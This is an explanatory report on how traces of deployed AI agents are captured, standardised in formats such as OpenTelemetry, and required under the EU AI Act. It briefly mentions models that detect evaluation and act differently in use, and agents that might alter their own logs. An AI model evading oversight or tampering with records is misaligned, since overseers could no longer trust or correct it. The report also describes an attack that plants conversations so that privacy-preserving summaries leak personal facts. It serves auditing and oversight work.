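# Evidence Logs for Deployed AI Systems: How Traces Are Collected, Standardised, Weighed and Audited

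## The records deployed AI systems leave, and where they are captured

An evidence log for an AI system records what the system did while people were using it: the requests it received, the text the model produced, the commands it ran and the results that came back. Engineers keep these logs mainly to find faults and control costs. Auditors, regulators and courts want them to find out what the system did when an accident happened. They have to rely on the records because a language model can respond differently to the same request, so running the system again does not show what it did the first time.

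A deployed AI system is an AI model in real use, together with its tools, its instructions and the software around it. The organisation that runs the system is its operator. The company that trained the model, and usually runs it on its own servers, is the model provider. Many deployed systems are now agents, which act through tools over many steps, for example by running commands or sending email. The model inside an agent only produces text. A program called the harness sends text to the model, reads the reply, carries out any action the reply specifies (a tool call) and passes the result back for the next step. The harness usually also records the run. The ordered record of one run is a trace, or trajectory, and a stored collection of traces or events is a log.

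*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists four kinds of information in each step of a trajectory: the agent's internal reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and what the environment returned. The reasoning is often a chain of thought, the working text that many models write before they answer.

### One run, step by step

Suppose a customer of an online shop tells the shop's AI assistant that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop is the operator. It rents a model from a provider and uses an outside company to handle payments. The table shows which records each step can leave, whether or not anyone keeps them.

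| Step | What happens | Possible record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer types the complaint | Chat history or screenshot; message with time and account | Customer; shop |
| Model input | The harness adds the shop's instructions, the list of tools and the earlier conversation, and sends it all to the model | Full text of the input | Shop; model provider |
| Model reply | The model reasons, then asks for a refund of £40 | Reply, tool call, and reasoning where the provider exposes it | Model provider; shop |
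| Tool call | The harness sends the refund order to the payment company | Order as sent; order as received | Shop; payment company |
| Result | The payment company answers, and the harness passes the answer to the model | Answer as sent; answer as the model received it | Payment company; shop; model provider |
| Final action | The assistant emails the customer that the money is on its way | Email; bank statement | Customer; shop; email company; bank |

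No single party has a complete record of the run. The customer never sees the instructions the harness added. The provider has the result only as the harness reported it, so if the harness reported a failed payment as "success", the same mistake would appear in the shop's trace and the provider's copy. The payment company's ledger and the customer's bank statement would show that the payment had failed.

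Real runs are longer than this one. Huo and colleagues note that agents fixing software problems often take more than 40 steps, and that the trajectory of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. If an agent misreads the user's instruction early on, the mistake can cause a failure many steps later. The final output may then show that something failed, but not at which step the run went wrong.

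### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers' tests before release are useful, but they run in controlled settings with inputs chosen in advance. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why the results may not carry over to deployment. Outputs vary even under identical conditions. Real users behave in ways that testers do not foresee, and a test of the model alone leaves out other parts of the finished system, such as cloud servers, tools and filters. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

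Testers also need a way to decide whether an agent's behaviour is correct, which Huo and colleagues, borrowing a term from software engineering, call the oracle problem. This is difficult because a task may have many acceptable answers and many acceptable routes to each. The tools that display an agent's steps are usually separate from those that run automated tests, so a developer may find a fault in a trajectory while debugging and never write a repeatable test for it. In open-source agent projects, only about 7–8% of tests cover matters such as security, performance or resilience.

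The report by Rao and colleagues, which has the official number NIST AI 800-4, came out in March 2026 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is the nearest thing to an official map of the field. "Post-deployment" there means the period after a system enters at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" means any type of measurement, continuous or not. The definition covers the system and whatever interacts with it directly, and leaves out wider matters such as economic trends. Rao and colleagues then sort monitoring into six categories:

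- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operational: does it keep up a consistent service across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is it transparent to the people who use it, and are its outputs good?
- security: is it safe against attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant laws, standards and guidelines?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

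Monitoring operations, checking compliance and studying large-scale impacts require very different records. Times and error counts are enough for much of operational monitoring. Answering a compliance question usually requires the content of the exchange and the rule that applied to it. Much of a system's large-scale impact happens outside anything a trace records.

The report's evidence is a collection of expert views. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a larger consortium, and reviewed 87 papers. Staff took notes instead of recording the sessions, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. The report is a good guide to what practitioners find hard, but it does not measure how often real logs fail, and it predates most of the tools for recording agents that appeared in 2026.

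Three of its findings bear directly on evidence. First, logging is fragmented. A system spread over many machines and companies leaves partial records in each, and delays between the parts make it impossible to capture the state of all the agents at one instant. Second, standards are missing for both how to monitor and what to measure, and one participant complained of having no standard "to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Third, the parties share information poorly. A model developer may not know how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports back. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and participants pointed out that firms have little incentive to report incidents.

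### Five places to capture a record

The richest record comes from code inside the harness, the agent's own software. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a typical design, in which a program wraps each of the agent's public methods (operations that other code can invoke) in recording code. The wrapper logs one event when the method starts and another when it finishes or fails, with the time taken. The log has an operational stream for method calls, a cognitive stream for prompts, replies and reasoning, and a contextual stream for traffic with websites, databases and files. Shared identifiers link the streams, so a reviewer can follow a plan to the database query it led to.

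The design also shows what such instrumentation misses. The wrapper stores only a summary of each method's arguments and results, so the exact values may be lost. It logs reasoning only where the model's reply contains a marked-off reasoning segment. AlSayyad and colleagues also designed the agent to keep running when logging fails. That is sensible for a shop, but it makes an investigator's work harder because the agent can go on acting while its record is incomplete. They report no measurements of how much of a real run their program captures. A more basic weakness is that the operator controls the software that writes the record, and an agent with enough access to its own machine might be able to alter it.

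**At a boundary.** A recorder can instead sit at a point that the agent's traffic has to cross. One such point is a gateway, a server between the agent and its outside tools. Another is the operating system. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, cite AgentSight, a program that uses a monitoring facility of the Linux kernel to watch both the agent's encrypted exchanges with its model and the effects on the machine, without any change to the agent's code. A boundary recorder catches actions that the harness never logged. It has trouble with meaning. The operating system can register that a process deleted a file, but somebody must still connect the deletion to a particular agent, task and instruction. (How far records kept outside the harness can prove a log complete is a question for later.)

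**At the model provider.** The provider can keep its own copy of every input and reply that passes through its servers. This copy does not depend on the operator's honesty about what the model wrote. Because it covers many customers, it can also reveal a pattern of abuse that no single operator would notice. It does not show what a tool actually did, what the harness did without asking the model, or what the agent sent to a competitor's model. Providers have begun to give such records to operators. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced traces in OpenTelemetry, an open format for tracing software, from the company's managed agents, programming interface and developer kits. Where a provider hosts the agent as well as the model, though, the harness's trace and the provider's copy come from the same company, so agreement between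 them is weaker evidence.

Companies study a sample of conversations because nobody can read millions a day. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Anthropic's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%. If that figure is a simple share of the sample, it represents about five conversations.

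Sampling works well for common behaviour but often misses rare behaviour. If a fraction p of conversations has some feature, a random sample of n conversations misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. For something that happens once in a million conversations, a sample of 250,000 misses it with probability e^(−0.25), or about 78%. A service with tens of millions of conversations a week would have dozens of such cases each week.

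**User complaints** are the only source here that needs no access to the system. The customer with the broken kettle knows that no money arrived, whatever the trace shows. But the people who complain are not representative of all users. A participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore automated feedback forms or fill them in only when unhappy, and other people do not know that they can report a problem. Users also cannot complain about problems they cannot see, such as a copy of their data being sent to the wrong place.

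### What agent logs most often leave out

Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 on how to record agents and how to organise and analyse the records. They compared logging methods on ten criteria, grouped under three headings.

| Heading | Criterion | What it asks of a logging method |
|---|---|---|
| Where to log | Execution | Does it link the events of a whole run? |
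| | Invocation | Does it catch individual calls to models and tools? |
| | Communication | Does it catch messages and handovers between agents or components? |
| What to log | Execution context | Does it keep the states, identities and relations of the agents involved? |
| | Input and result | Does it keep the content of prompts, replies, tool arguments and results? |
| | Runtime metadata | Does it keep times, delays, token counts or costs? |
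| | Reasoning | Does it keep plans or rationales that the agent exposes? |
| | Permission information | Does it keep the access rights under which an action ran? |
| How to log | Integrated instrumentation | Does code inside the agent's software write the record? |
| | Boundary interception | Does a recorder at a tool, gateway, protocol or system boundary write it? |

Reasoning and permissions are the least consistently recorded content. Inputs, outputs and times are easy to capture because they already pass through the software, but the model must expose its reasoning, and each permission must be linked to the action it allowed. Exchanges between agents are recorded less consistently than each agent's own activity. Most methods rely on instrumentation inside the agent's software, and only a few combine it with a recorder at a boundary.

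Omitting an assistant's permissions from a trace makes accountability harder, because a reviewer may be unable to tell whether an action was a breach. For example, a trace may record the time and amount of a £400 refund without recording whether the shop had authorised the assistant to refund more than £50.

Later analysis cannot fill such gaps. Wang and colleagues describe a system named Watson that reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but the reconstruction is an inference, not part of the original record. They propose that designers start with the question a log must answer and identify the smallest set of records sufficient to answer it, since a larger trace is not necessarily more useful. Their survey draws mainly on academic conferences and journals and excludes industrial documentation that lacks enough technical detail, so it describes research systems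 better than the systems companies run.

### Summaries in place of conversations

Conversations with AI systems contain medical histories, legal troubles and business plans. A provider that wants to learn from them, or to publish something about them, has a strong reason not to let anybody read them. The best-documented answer is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, built at Anthropic. It works in stages:

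1. A model reads each conversation and extracts "facets", such as the topic or the task. Plain program code computes others, such as the number of turns.
2. The system turns one facet into a numerical vector that represents its meaning, and groups conversations whose vectors lie close together.
3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a short description.
4. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse.

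These stages include several privacy protections. The model is instructed to omit private details when it summarises a conversation and when it describes a group. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still contains private information. The analyst receives only the descriptions and the counts.

On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, against 5% for random guessing. It costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. It has revealed activity that reading conversations one at a time would miss, including a network of accounts that produced search-engine spam through requests that each looked harmless. For that safety work, however, Anthropic switches off the size thresholds and the final privacy check, which otherwise help keep results anonymous,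 and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent and is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. A reviewer also cannot use it to check whether a particular agent did a particular thing on a particular day.

A less obvious loss is the ability to check the categories themselves. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies designed by three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, using the tool, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights that year. Each study used about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, the model Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw the final categories and percentages. The Stanford group reported that over half of conversations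 involved people delegating consequential work. A sceptic would ordinarily read a hundred of those conversations to check whether "consequential" was a fair description, but nobody can do that here, and Anthropic concedes that this makes errors hard to catch. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

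Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) shows how the wording of questions can distort the results. If every conversation must be given a judgement, it will get one even where there is nothing to judge. A question about problems, for example, will turn up problems everywhere unless "none" is an allowed answer. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford data because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading descriptions. Its staff also removed or redacted groups that covered between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations reviewed in each study, mostly to avoid publicising ways around its safeguards, and gave the researchers brief reasons. The samples excluded business customers.

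The privacy layers do not guarantee privacy either. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that an outsider who plants conversations in the data can make the summaries leak private facts about somebody else. Anthropic had earlier commissioned a team at Imperial College London to audit the pilot data, and the team could not reidentify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider that people close to the outside researchers might have both the motive and the knowledge to plant conversations. Anthropic regards planting as possible but far too laborious for the reward, since it publishes the sampling window only after a study. Planted conversations could also make the summaries less reliable as evidence, by making a topic look more common than it is.

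Other researchers have looked for a mathematical guarantee. *Urania* (2025) produces summaries like Clio's under differential privacy, a property of the procedure that turns data into published output. In its usual form it requires that, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one contribution, and any set S of possible outputs,

P(output from D lies in S) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D′ lies in S) + δ,

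where ε and δ are small numbers that fix the strength of the protection. With ε = 1 and δ near zero, one contribution can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. Much depends on what counts as a contribution. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that Urania's analysis protects one conversation, so a person with many conversations can still affect several parts of the output. *SHIP* (2026) is a further system whose published insights carry a differential-privacy guarantee.

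The guarantee also limits what a reviewer can learn, because it ensures that the published result would have been almost as likely if any given conversation had never taken place. A summary with that property can support a statement about how people in general use a system, but it is by design almost worthless as evidence about one incident.

### When a company promises to keep nothing

Many regulated businesses buy AI services on zero-data-retention terms. Under these terms, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the provider analyses prompts and responses and then discards them. Automated checks can still run during use, but nobody can get the text from the provider afterwards.

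From 9 June 2026, Anthropic applied a new retention policy for its most capable models to organisations that had previously had zero retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* gives the period as 30 days. Anthropic justified the policy in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) on the grounds that some misuse, such as the theft of a customer's credentials, is hard to detect unless somebody can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour.

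Customers objected, and in September the company announced a compromise. The activity data goes into cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys, where Anthropic's automated systems monitor it. When they flag something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before. Anthropic planned to phase in its version from autumn 2026, with zero retention for eligible customers in the meantime.

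The arrangement preserves the evidence but changes who holds it. The Stack reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies, so the operator, whose conduct may be in question, decides how long the provider-side record lasts.

The records a reviewer can still find therefore depend on who promised to keep nothing. If only the provider keeps nothing, the operator's trace may be complete, but there is no provider's copy to compare it with. If only the operator keeps nothing, the provider may still have the prompts and replies. If neither keeps anything, the conversation survives only if the user saved it. In the kettle case, that leaves the payment company's ledger, the email and the bank statement, which can show whether a refund went out but not the assistant's instructions or the text that led it to act.

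## Record formats and the legal duty to log

In the kettle case, the shop, the model provider and the payment company each hold part of the record of one refund. To combine these parts, a reviewer must know that "amount" in one file and "value" in another are the same quantity, in the same currency, for the same order. A schema, which is an agreed list of fields with their meanings and permitted values, settles this in advance. The European Union's AI Act will soon require the makers and users of some AI systems to keep logs, but it leaves the format almost entirely open.

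### What a schema fixes

A schema has to fix units and types as well as field names, which are easier to settle. If the payment company stores money in pence, it records the £40 refund as 4000, and a reviewer who reads that as pounds will think the assistant refunded 100 times the actual amount. If one program writes the number 42 and another writes the text "42", software that adds up the column may skip the second value or fail.

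A shared identifier, such as an order number that appears in both the shop's trace and the payment company's ledger, lets a reviewer match the two records. Matching by time alone fails when the shop sends several refunds in the same second. Parent-child links record which step started another, so a reviewer can distinguish a refund that the assistant ordered from one that a staff member ordered at the same moment. Each record also needs its schema version, because a field's name or meaning may have changed since the record was written.

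### One refund in OpenTelemetry

Many suppliers of agent software are moving towards OpenTelemetry, the open tracing format that Anthropic adopted for its agent traces. OpenTelemetry has a transport format, which carries records from one program to another, and separate "semantic conventions", which set the fields' names and meanings. Two companies can exchange records through the transport format and still name or interpret the fields differently.

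The basic unit is a span, the record of one operation. It has a start time, an end time, an identifier, its parent span's identifier and named values called attributes. The table shows the refund as four spans, with attribute names from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The values are illustrative, and the model names are the documentation's examples.

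| Span | Parent | Attributes the software normally fills in | Attributes somebody must switch on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent RefundAssistant` | None | `gen_ai.operation.name`: `invoke_agent`; `gen_ai.provider.name`: `openai`; `gen_ai.agent.version`: `1.0.0`; `gen_ai.conversation.id`: `conv_81` | `gen_ai.system_instructions`: the shop's refund rules |
| `chat gpt-4` | `invoke_agent` | `gen_ai.operation.name`: `chat`; `gen_ai.provider.name`: `openai`; `gen_ai.request.model`: `gpt-4`; `gen_ai.response.model`: `gpt-4-0613`; `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`: `1200` | `gen_ai.input.messages`: the complaint; `gen_ai.output.messages`: the model's request for a refund |
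| `execute_tool issue_refund` | `invoke_agent` | `gen_ai.operation.name`: `execute_tool`; `gen_ai.tool.name`: `issue_refund`; `gen_ai.tool.call.id`: `call_17` | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`: order 5512, £40; `gen_ai.tool.call.result`: "accepted" |
| `chat gpt-4` | `invoke_agent` | As in the first `chat` span, with `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`: `["stop"]` | `gen_ai.output.messages`: the text of the email |

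The two model fields are useful evidence because they show when the shop asked for a model by a general name and received a particular dated version. The provider's name is less reliable. Software fills it in from its "best knowledge", and OpenTelemetry warns that it may be wrong, because many services can be reached through OpenAI's interface while running another company's model.

The conventions grade each attribute as required, conditionally required, recommended or opt-in. The only attribute always required on a tool span is the operation name, `execute_tool`. The tool's name is only recommended, although it should also appear in the span's title. The conventions don't give the tool span a conversation identifier, so a reviewer has to follow the link to the parent span to find which customer's complaint led to the refund. If a program drops the parent span, that connection may be lost.

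A tool span does not appear automatically either. Tool calls often run in the application's own code, which automatic recorders may not reach, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add the missing spans by hand. If the shop's engineers forgot to do this for the refund function, the trace would include the model's request for a refund only if the shop had switched on `gen_ai.output.messages`. With the default settings, the trace would show two model calls and no sign of the refund.

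### Why the words are usually missing

Content is off by default for practical reasons. Instructions, user messages and model replies are often large, so they are expensive to store. They may contain personal data that the law protects. The engineers who need to see response times may also have no business reading customers' complaints. OpenTelemetry therefore offers developers three patterns:

- Record no instructions, inputs or outputs. This is the default.
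- Record them on the spans themselves. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable where volumes are manageable and the storage complies with any privacy rules, for example in testing before release.
- Store the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and put a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with sensitive data or large volumes.

Without content, the kettle trace records that the assistant called `issue_refund`, when it did so, how long the call took and whether it raised an error. It does not record the order, the payment company's response or the amount, so a £40 refund and a £400 refund look the same. A reviewer also cannot see whether the customer asked for a refund or whether the shop's instructions allowed one. The trace is enough to explain why the assistant was slow, but not to decide whether it broke a rule.

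The third pattern looks best for evidence, but it depends on a second store that must be preserved along with the trace. If the operator deletes the content after 30 days and keeps the spans for a year, the spans will refer to content that no longer exists. In the documentation from before the conventions moved to a new location in 2026, the common method for recording references to outside content was still marked "TODO".

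Content that a program did record may also differ from what the model received. Recording software may filter or shorten messages. An operator can also install a small program, called a hook, that changes the content before it is recorded, for example to remove card numbers. OpenTelemetry recommends that the software then record the changed version. A reviewer who finds a harmless instruction in `gen_ai.input.messages` therefore needs to know whether a hook was running and what it removed.

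### A vocabulary that keeps changing

According to Greptime (2026), a database company, the OpenTelemetry working group on generative AI began in April 2024 with the modest aim of defining a standard set of attributes for calls to language models. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, dates the first usable version to mid-2025. The mid-2024 versions barely covered tools, agents or retrieval. Version 1.37 introduced structured messages, and versions 1.38 to 1.41 filled many of the remaining gaps.

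The changes broke continuity with older records. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* attribute list renames `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name` and `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` to `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. It also drops two older fields for the text of prompts and replies without a direct replacement. Permitted values have changed too. The company xAI, for example, was `xai` under the old field and is `x_ai` under the new one. A reviewer who searches two years of logs for one spelling will miss entries that use the other, and the search will not return an error.

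Old and new versions also run side by side. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells developers whose software already follows version 1.36 or earlier not to change what it emits by default. Operators must set an option to get the newer fields. This keeps existing dashboards from breaking suddenly, but two up-to-date installations of the same recording software can produce different fields.

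OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for its generative-AI conventions on 5 May 2026, and it had 123 open issues later that month. Version 1.42.0 of the main conventions, released in June, moved all the generative-AI definitions there and left deprecated stubs in their place. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) explains that the working group can now revise the definitions without waiting for the main release cycle. The old page, now titled OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, only points readers to the new repository. Wang (2026) checked the new repository on 21 August for *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software company TrueFoundry. The repository still had "Development" status and no official release, but by then it also covered planning and memory operations, which the list in the old repository lacked.

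Software that claims to follow the conventions often does so only in part. Groves, an engineer at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, ranked the tools that write these records in May 2026:

- Spring AI used the right names but wrote every value as text, including token counts.
- OpenLIT came close to the specification, but attached tool calls to the parent span as attributes instead of giving each its own `execute_tool` span.
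- OpenInference and Langfuse removed the standard attributes and rewrote them under names of their own.
- Some teams ran an outside recorder on top of a framework that already wrote its own spans, which can produce duplicates.

Each of these faults can mislead an investigator. A search for `execute_tool` spans in OpenLIT's records would find no refunds, and a count of spans in a system with two recorders might count every refund twice. Groves calls the ranking personal, and it doesn't measure how common the faults are in live systems. But Groves had worked on implementations directly, and the talk's abstract describes teams that Groves found sending older or non-standard records while believing they complied. A talk on the programme of Open Source Summit Europe (2026) that October still described the field as fragmented, with several vocabularies solving the same problems under incompatible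 names.

### Formats that keep the whole transcript

Unlike the shop's engineers, people who test agents before release need a full record of what the agent did, and their test material seldom includes customers' secrets. Their formats therefore keep content by default.

Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, writes one log per evaluation. The log holds the settings, the overall results and a record of every sample (one attempt at one test item). Each record includes the messages, the final output, the scores and an ordered list of events such as model calls and tool calls. Harbor, a framework for running agents on test tasks, has a narrower format called the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format, in which a file describes one run as a numbered list of steps. Each step has a source (system, user or agent) and may hold a message, the agent's reasoning, its tool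 calls and the resulting observations. Each observation can include the identifier of the call that produced it.

Harbor's format is simpler for comparing runs by different agents, because it has few fields and treats every agent alike. Inspect's is better for checking a published score, since the log contains both the transcript and the grade. In the kettle case, either would record the £40, the shop's instructions and the reply from the payment tool. Neither solves the problem of joining partial records from several companies, which OpenTelemetry addresses with shared trace identifiers. An operator could use both kinds of format, recording the sequence of events across companies in spans and keeping the content in a transcript in restricted storage.

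### Fields for permission

At the time of the move, OpenTelemetry's attribute list had no field for approval. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* argues that the conventions are implicitly written for readers looking for bugs. They identify the software that ran and the arguments it passed, but have no standard fields for who authorised the agent, whether a policy permitted the call, or which human approval covered which action. A trace of the £400 refund described earlier can therefore conform fully and still omit the shop's £50 limit. Operators can add custom attributes, but a reviewer then has to learn the names each operator uses.

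A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is also trying to fill this gap. The group works on identity for software that runs across several systems, and its draft-ietf-wimse-aims sets seven minimum fields for an agent's audit record. These include the agent's authenticated identity, the user or system it acted for, and the decision on whether to allow the action, all of which an auditor of the £400 refund would want. The document is an Internet-Draft, so it can still change.

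Even a complete schema cannot stop someone from editing the record afterwards. To guard against this, designers chain entries together with cryptographic hashes, which the next section explains.

### Same fields, different meanings

Suppose two shops adopt the same schema, in which every refund record has a tool name, an amount in pounds, a status and an approval.

| Field | Both shops write | What it means at shop A | What it means at shop B |
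|---|---|---|---|
| `tool` | `issue_refund` | Send a refund order | Send a refund order |
| `status` | `success` | The payment company accepted the order | The money reached the customer |
| `approval` | `approved` | The amount was under a limit that software checked | A member of staff read the case and agreed |

Each shop sends 1,000 refund orders. For each shop, the payment company accepts 980 orders and 930 customers receive their money. Shop A counts accepted orders as successes and reports a rate of 98%, while shop B counts customers who received their money and reports 93%. A regulator who ranked the shops on these figures would place shop A higher because its definition is looser, even though both performed identically. The approval field would be more misleading still, because "approved" at shop A does not show that a person reviewed anything.

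In an Inspect log, the status "success" means that the evaluation ran to completion, even if the agent failed every task. A reviewer has to look at the scores to find out how the agent did. Inspect also records approvals, with the decision and the name of the approver, but the approver can be a person or an automatic rule. An export that includes only the decision doesn't show which of them made it.

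The term "error" is ambiguous in the same way. The conventions require an `error.type` on a tool span only if the operation ended in an error. A breakdown of the payment company's server clearly meets that condition. But if the server works and returns a message that the refund was declined, one developer may treat the call as a failure and another as a success. OpenTelemetry acknowledges a similar ambiguity in evaluation scores, where a score of 1 may mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another, so it provides a separate text label and asks developers to document the label's possible values.

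Wang and colleagues conclude from their survey that records with the same structure do not necessarily mean the same thing. Software can check structure. Groves recommends Weaver, a tool that compares attributes with OpenTelemetry's registry of permitted names and would catch many of the faults in the ranking. It could not catch the difference between the two shops, because both sets of records are valid. A reviewer has to obtain each operator's written definitions or test the records against something outside them. For example, fifty of the refunds that shop A recorded as successful would have no matching payment in customers' bank statements.

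### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act imposes logging duties on high-risk systems. These are mainly systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and border control, along with AI that serves a safety function in certain regulated products. A program that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but a shop's refund assistant almost certainly would not.

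Under the Act, the operator is the "deployer". The "provider" is the company that develops the AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, even if it rents the underlying model. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on a rented model and sells it to an employer, the firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The company that trained the model does not become the tool's provider just by supplying the model.

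| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs that are under its control, for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs that are under its control, for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, according to a plan |

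Under Article 12, the events a system must be able to record depend on the purposes of the log. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an account by the German technology association, lists three. The log must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after sale under Article 72, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. The Act does not require a recruitment tool's log to contain prompts, replies, model versions or approvals. The provider has to work out which events serve the three purposes, and a log that serves them may not be enough to settle a particular dispute.

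Remote biometric identification is the exception. This means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing faces from a camera with a database, and it does not include checks that a person is who they claim to be, such as unlocking a phone. For these systems, Article 12 lists four minimum items:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
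- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item supports another rule in the Act, under which at least two people must normally confirm a match before anybody acts on it. With these four items, an investigator can find out which image triggered a wrongful stop, which database supplied the name and who confirmed the match. The minimum does not include input that produced no match. From a log that held only the minimum, an investigator could not tell how often the system failed to recognise somebody it should have recognised, so the log could not support a claim about the system's overall accuracy.

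Articles 19 and 26(6) require logs to be kept for at least six months. The period must also be appropriate to the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly data protection law, can change it. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. Six months is still short for some kinds of harm. A rejected applicant who first suspects discrimination after seven months may find that the employer has deleted the log. The employer would then have to argue that six months was appropriate for a recruitment system. A court might doubt this, but the applicant would still lack the log as evidence.

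The words "under its control" leave another gap, because Articles 19 and 26(6) do not oblige the firm or the employer to keep logs that neither controls. In the recruitment example, the model's supplier may hold some of the most useful records, and under the retention terms described earlier it may keep prompts for 30 days or not at all. A careful provider would therefore design the tool so that its own log captures what a reviewer will need.

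Article 72 gives the provider an active duty. It has to gather data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, which may come from deployers or other sources, and use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. This bears on the problem that participants in the NIST workshops described, in which a developer does not know how customers use its product. (Reports of serious incidents fall under a separate provision, Article 73.)

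None of the high-risk duties applied yet in December 2026. Most would have applied from 2 August 2026 under the original Act, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), took effect on 27 July. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An employer that used a recruitment tool in the autumn of 2026 therefore had no duty under Article 26(6) to keep its logs, although other laws might have required it to.

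### Two draft standards

Standards bodies are writing the technical detail that Article 12 leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* gives the standard's scope as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging among other topics and refers to ISO/IEC 24970.

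According to VDE's summary, the December 2025 draft of the international standard has three triggers for logging: ordinary operation, automated monitoring, and human oversight, which includes interventions by users or operators. For errors, the log must capture the code, message, severity and context, and what happened next, including retries, fallbacks, notices to the user and recovery. Retries matter in the kettle case because an assistant that gets no answer from the payment company and tries again may pay the customer twice.

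For an auditor, the draft's most important addition is human oversight, because OpenTelemetry's list has no field for a person's approval. The draft is otherwise looser than OpenTelemetry, with no fixed schema and only a sample information model that developers can adapt. Two companies could both follow it and still produce logs that no single program could read. The draft lets third parties see logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and eventual deletion. These conditions are sensible for personal data, but they give an operator grounds to refuse an independent researcher.

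*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European draft maps it to the Act. According to VDE, the European draft covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, what to log for the provider's and the deployer's monitoring, what the instructions for use must contain, and the special rules for remote biometric identification. It also distinguishes changes inside the system, such as sensor values or performance, from changes outside it, such as new users or a new environment. Once the European Commission has formally accepted such a European standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

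Neither text was final in the middle of 2026. National standards bodies had from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026 to vote on the international draft (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, 2025). Smith reported that by 5 June this draft had reached the final-draft stage, the last before publication, while prEN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, where national bodies comment and vote on a draft. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, uses the number "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", but it describes the European version as a final draft, and the number alone does not establish that ISO has published the standard.

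*prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry from the enquiry stage, gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the European version of the international standard. If that date holds, providers will have less than six months between the finished text and the first deadline in December 2027. They cannot reasonably wait for the text, because a system cannot retroactively record events it was not built to capture.

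### Whether to fix the format now

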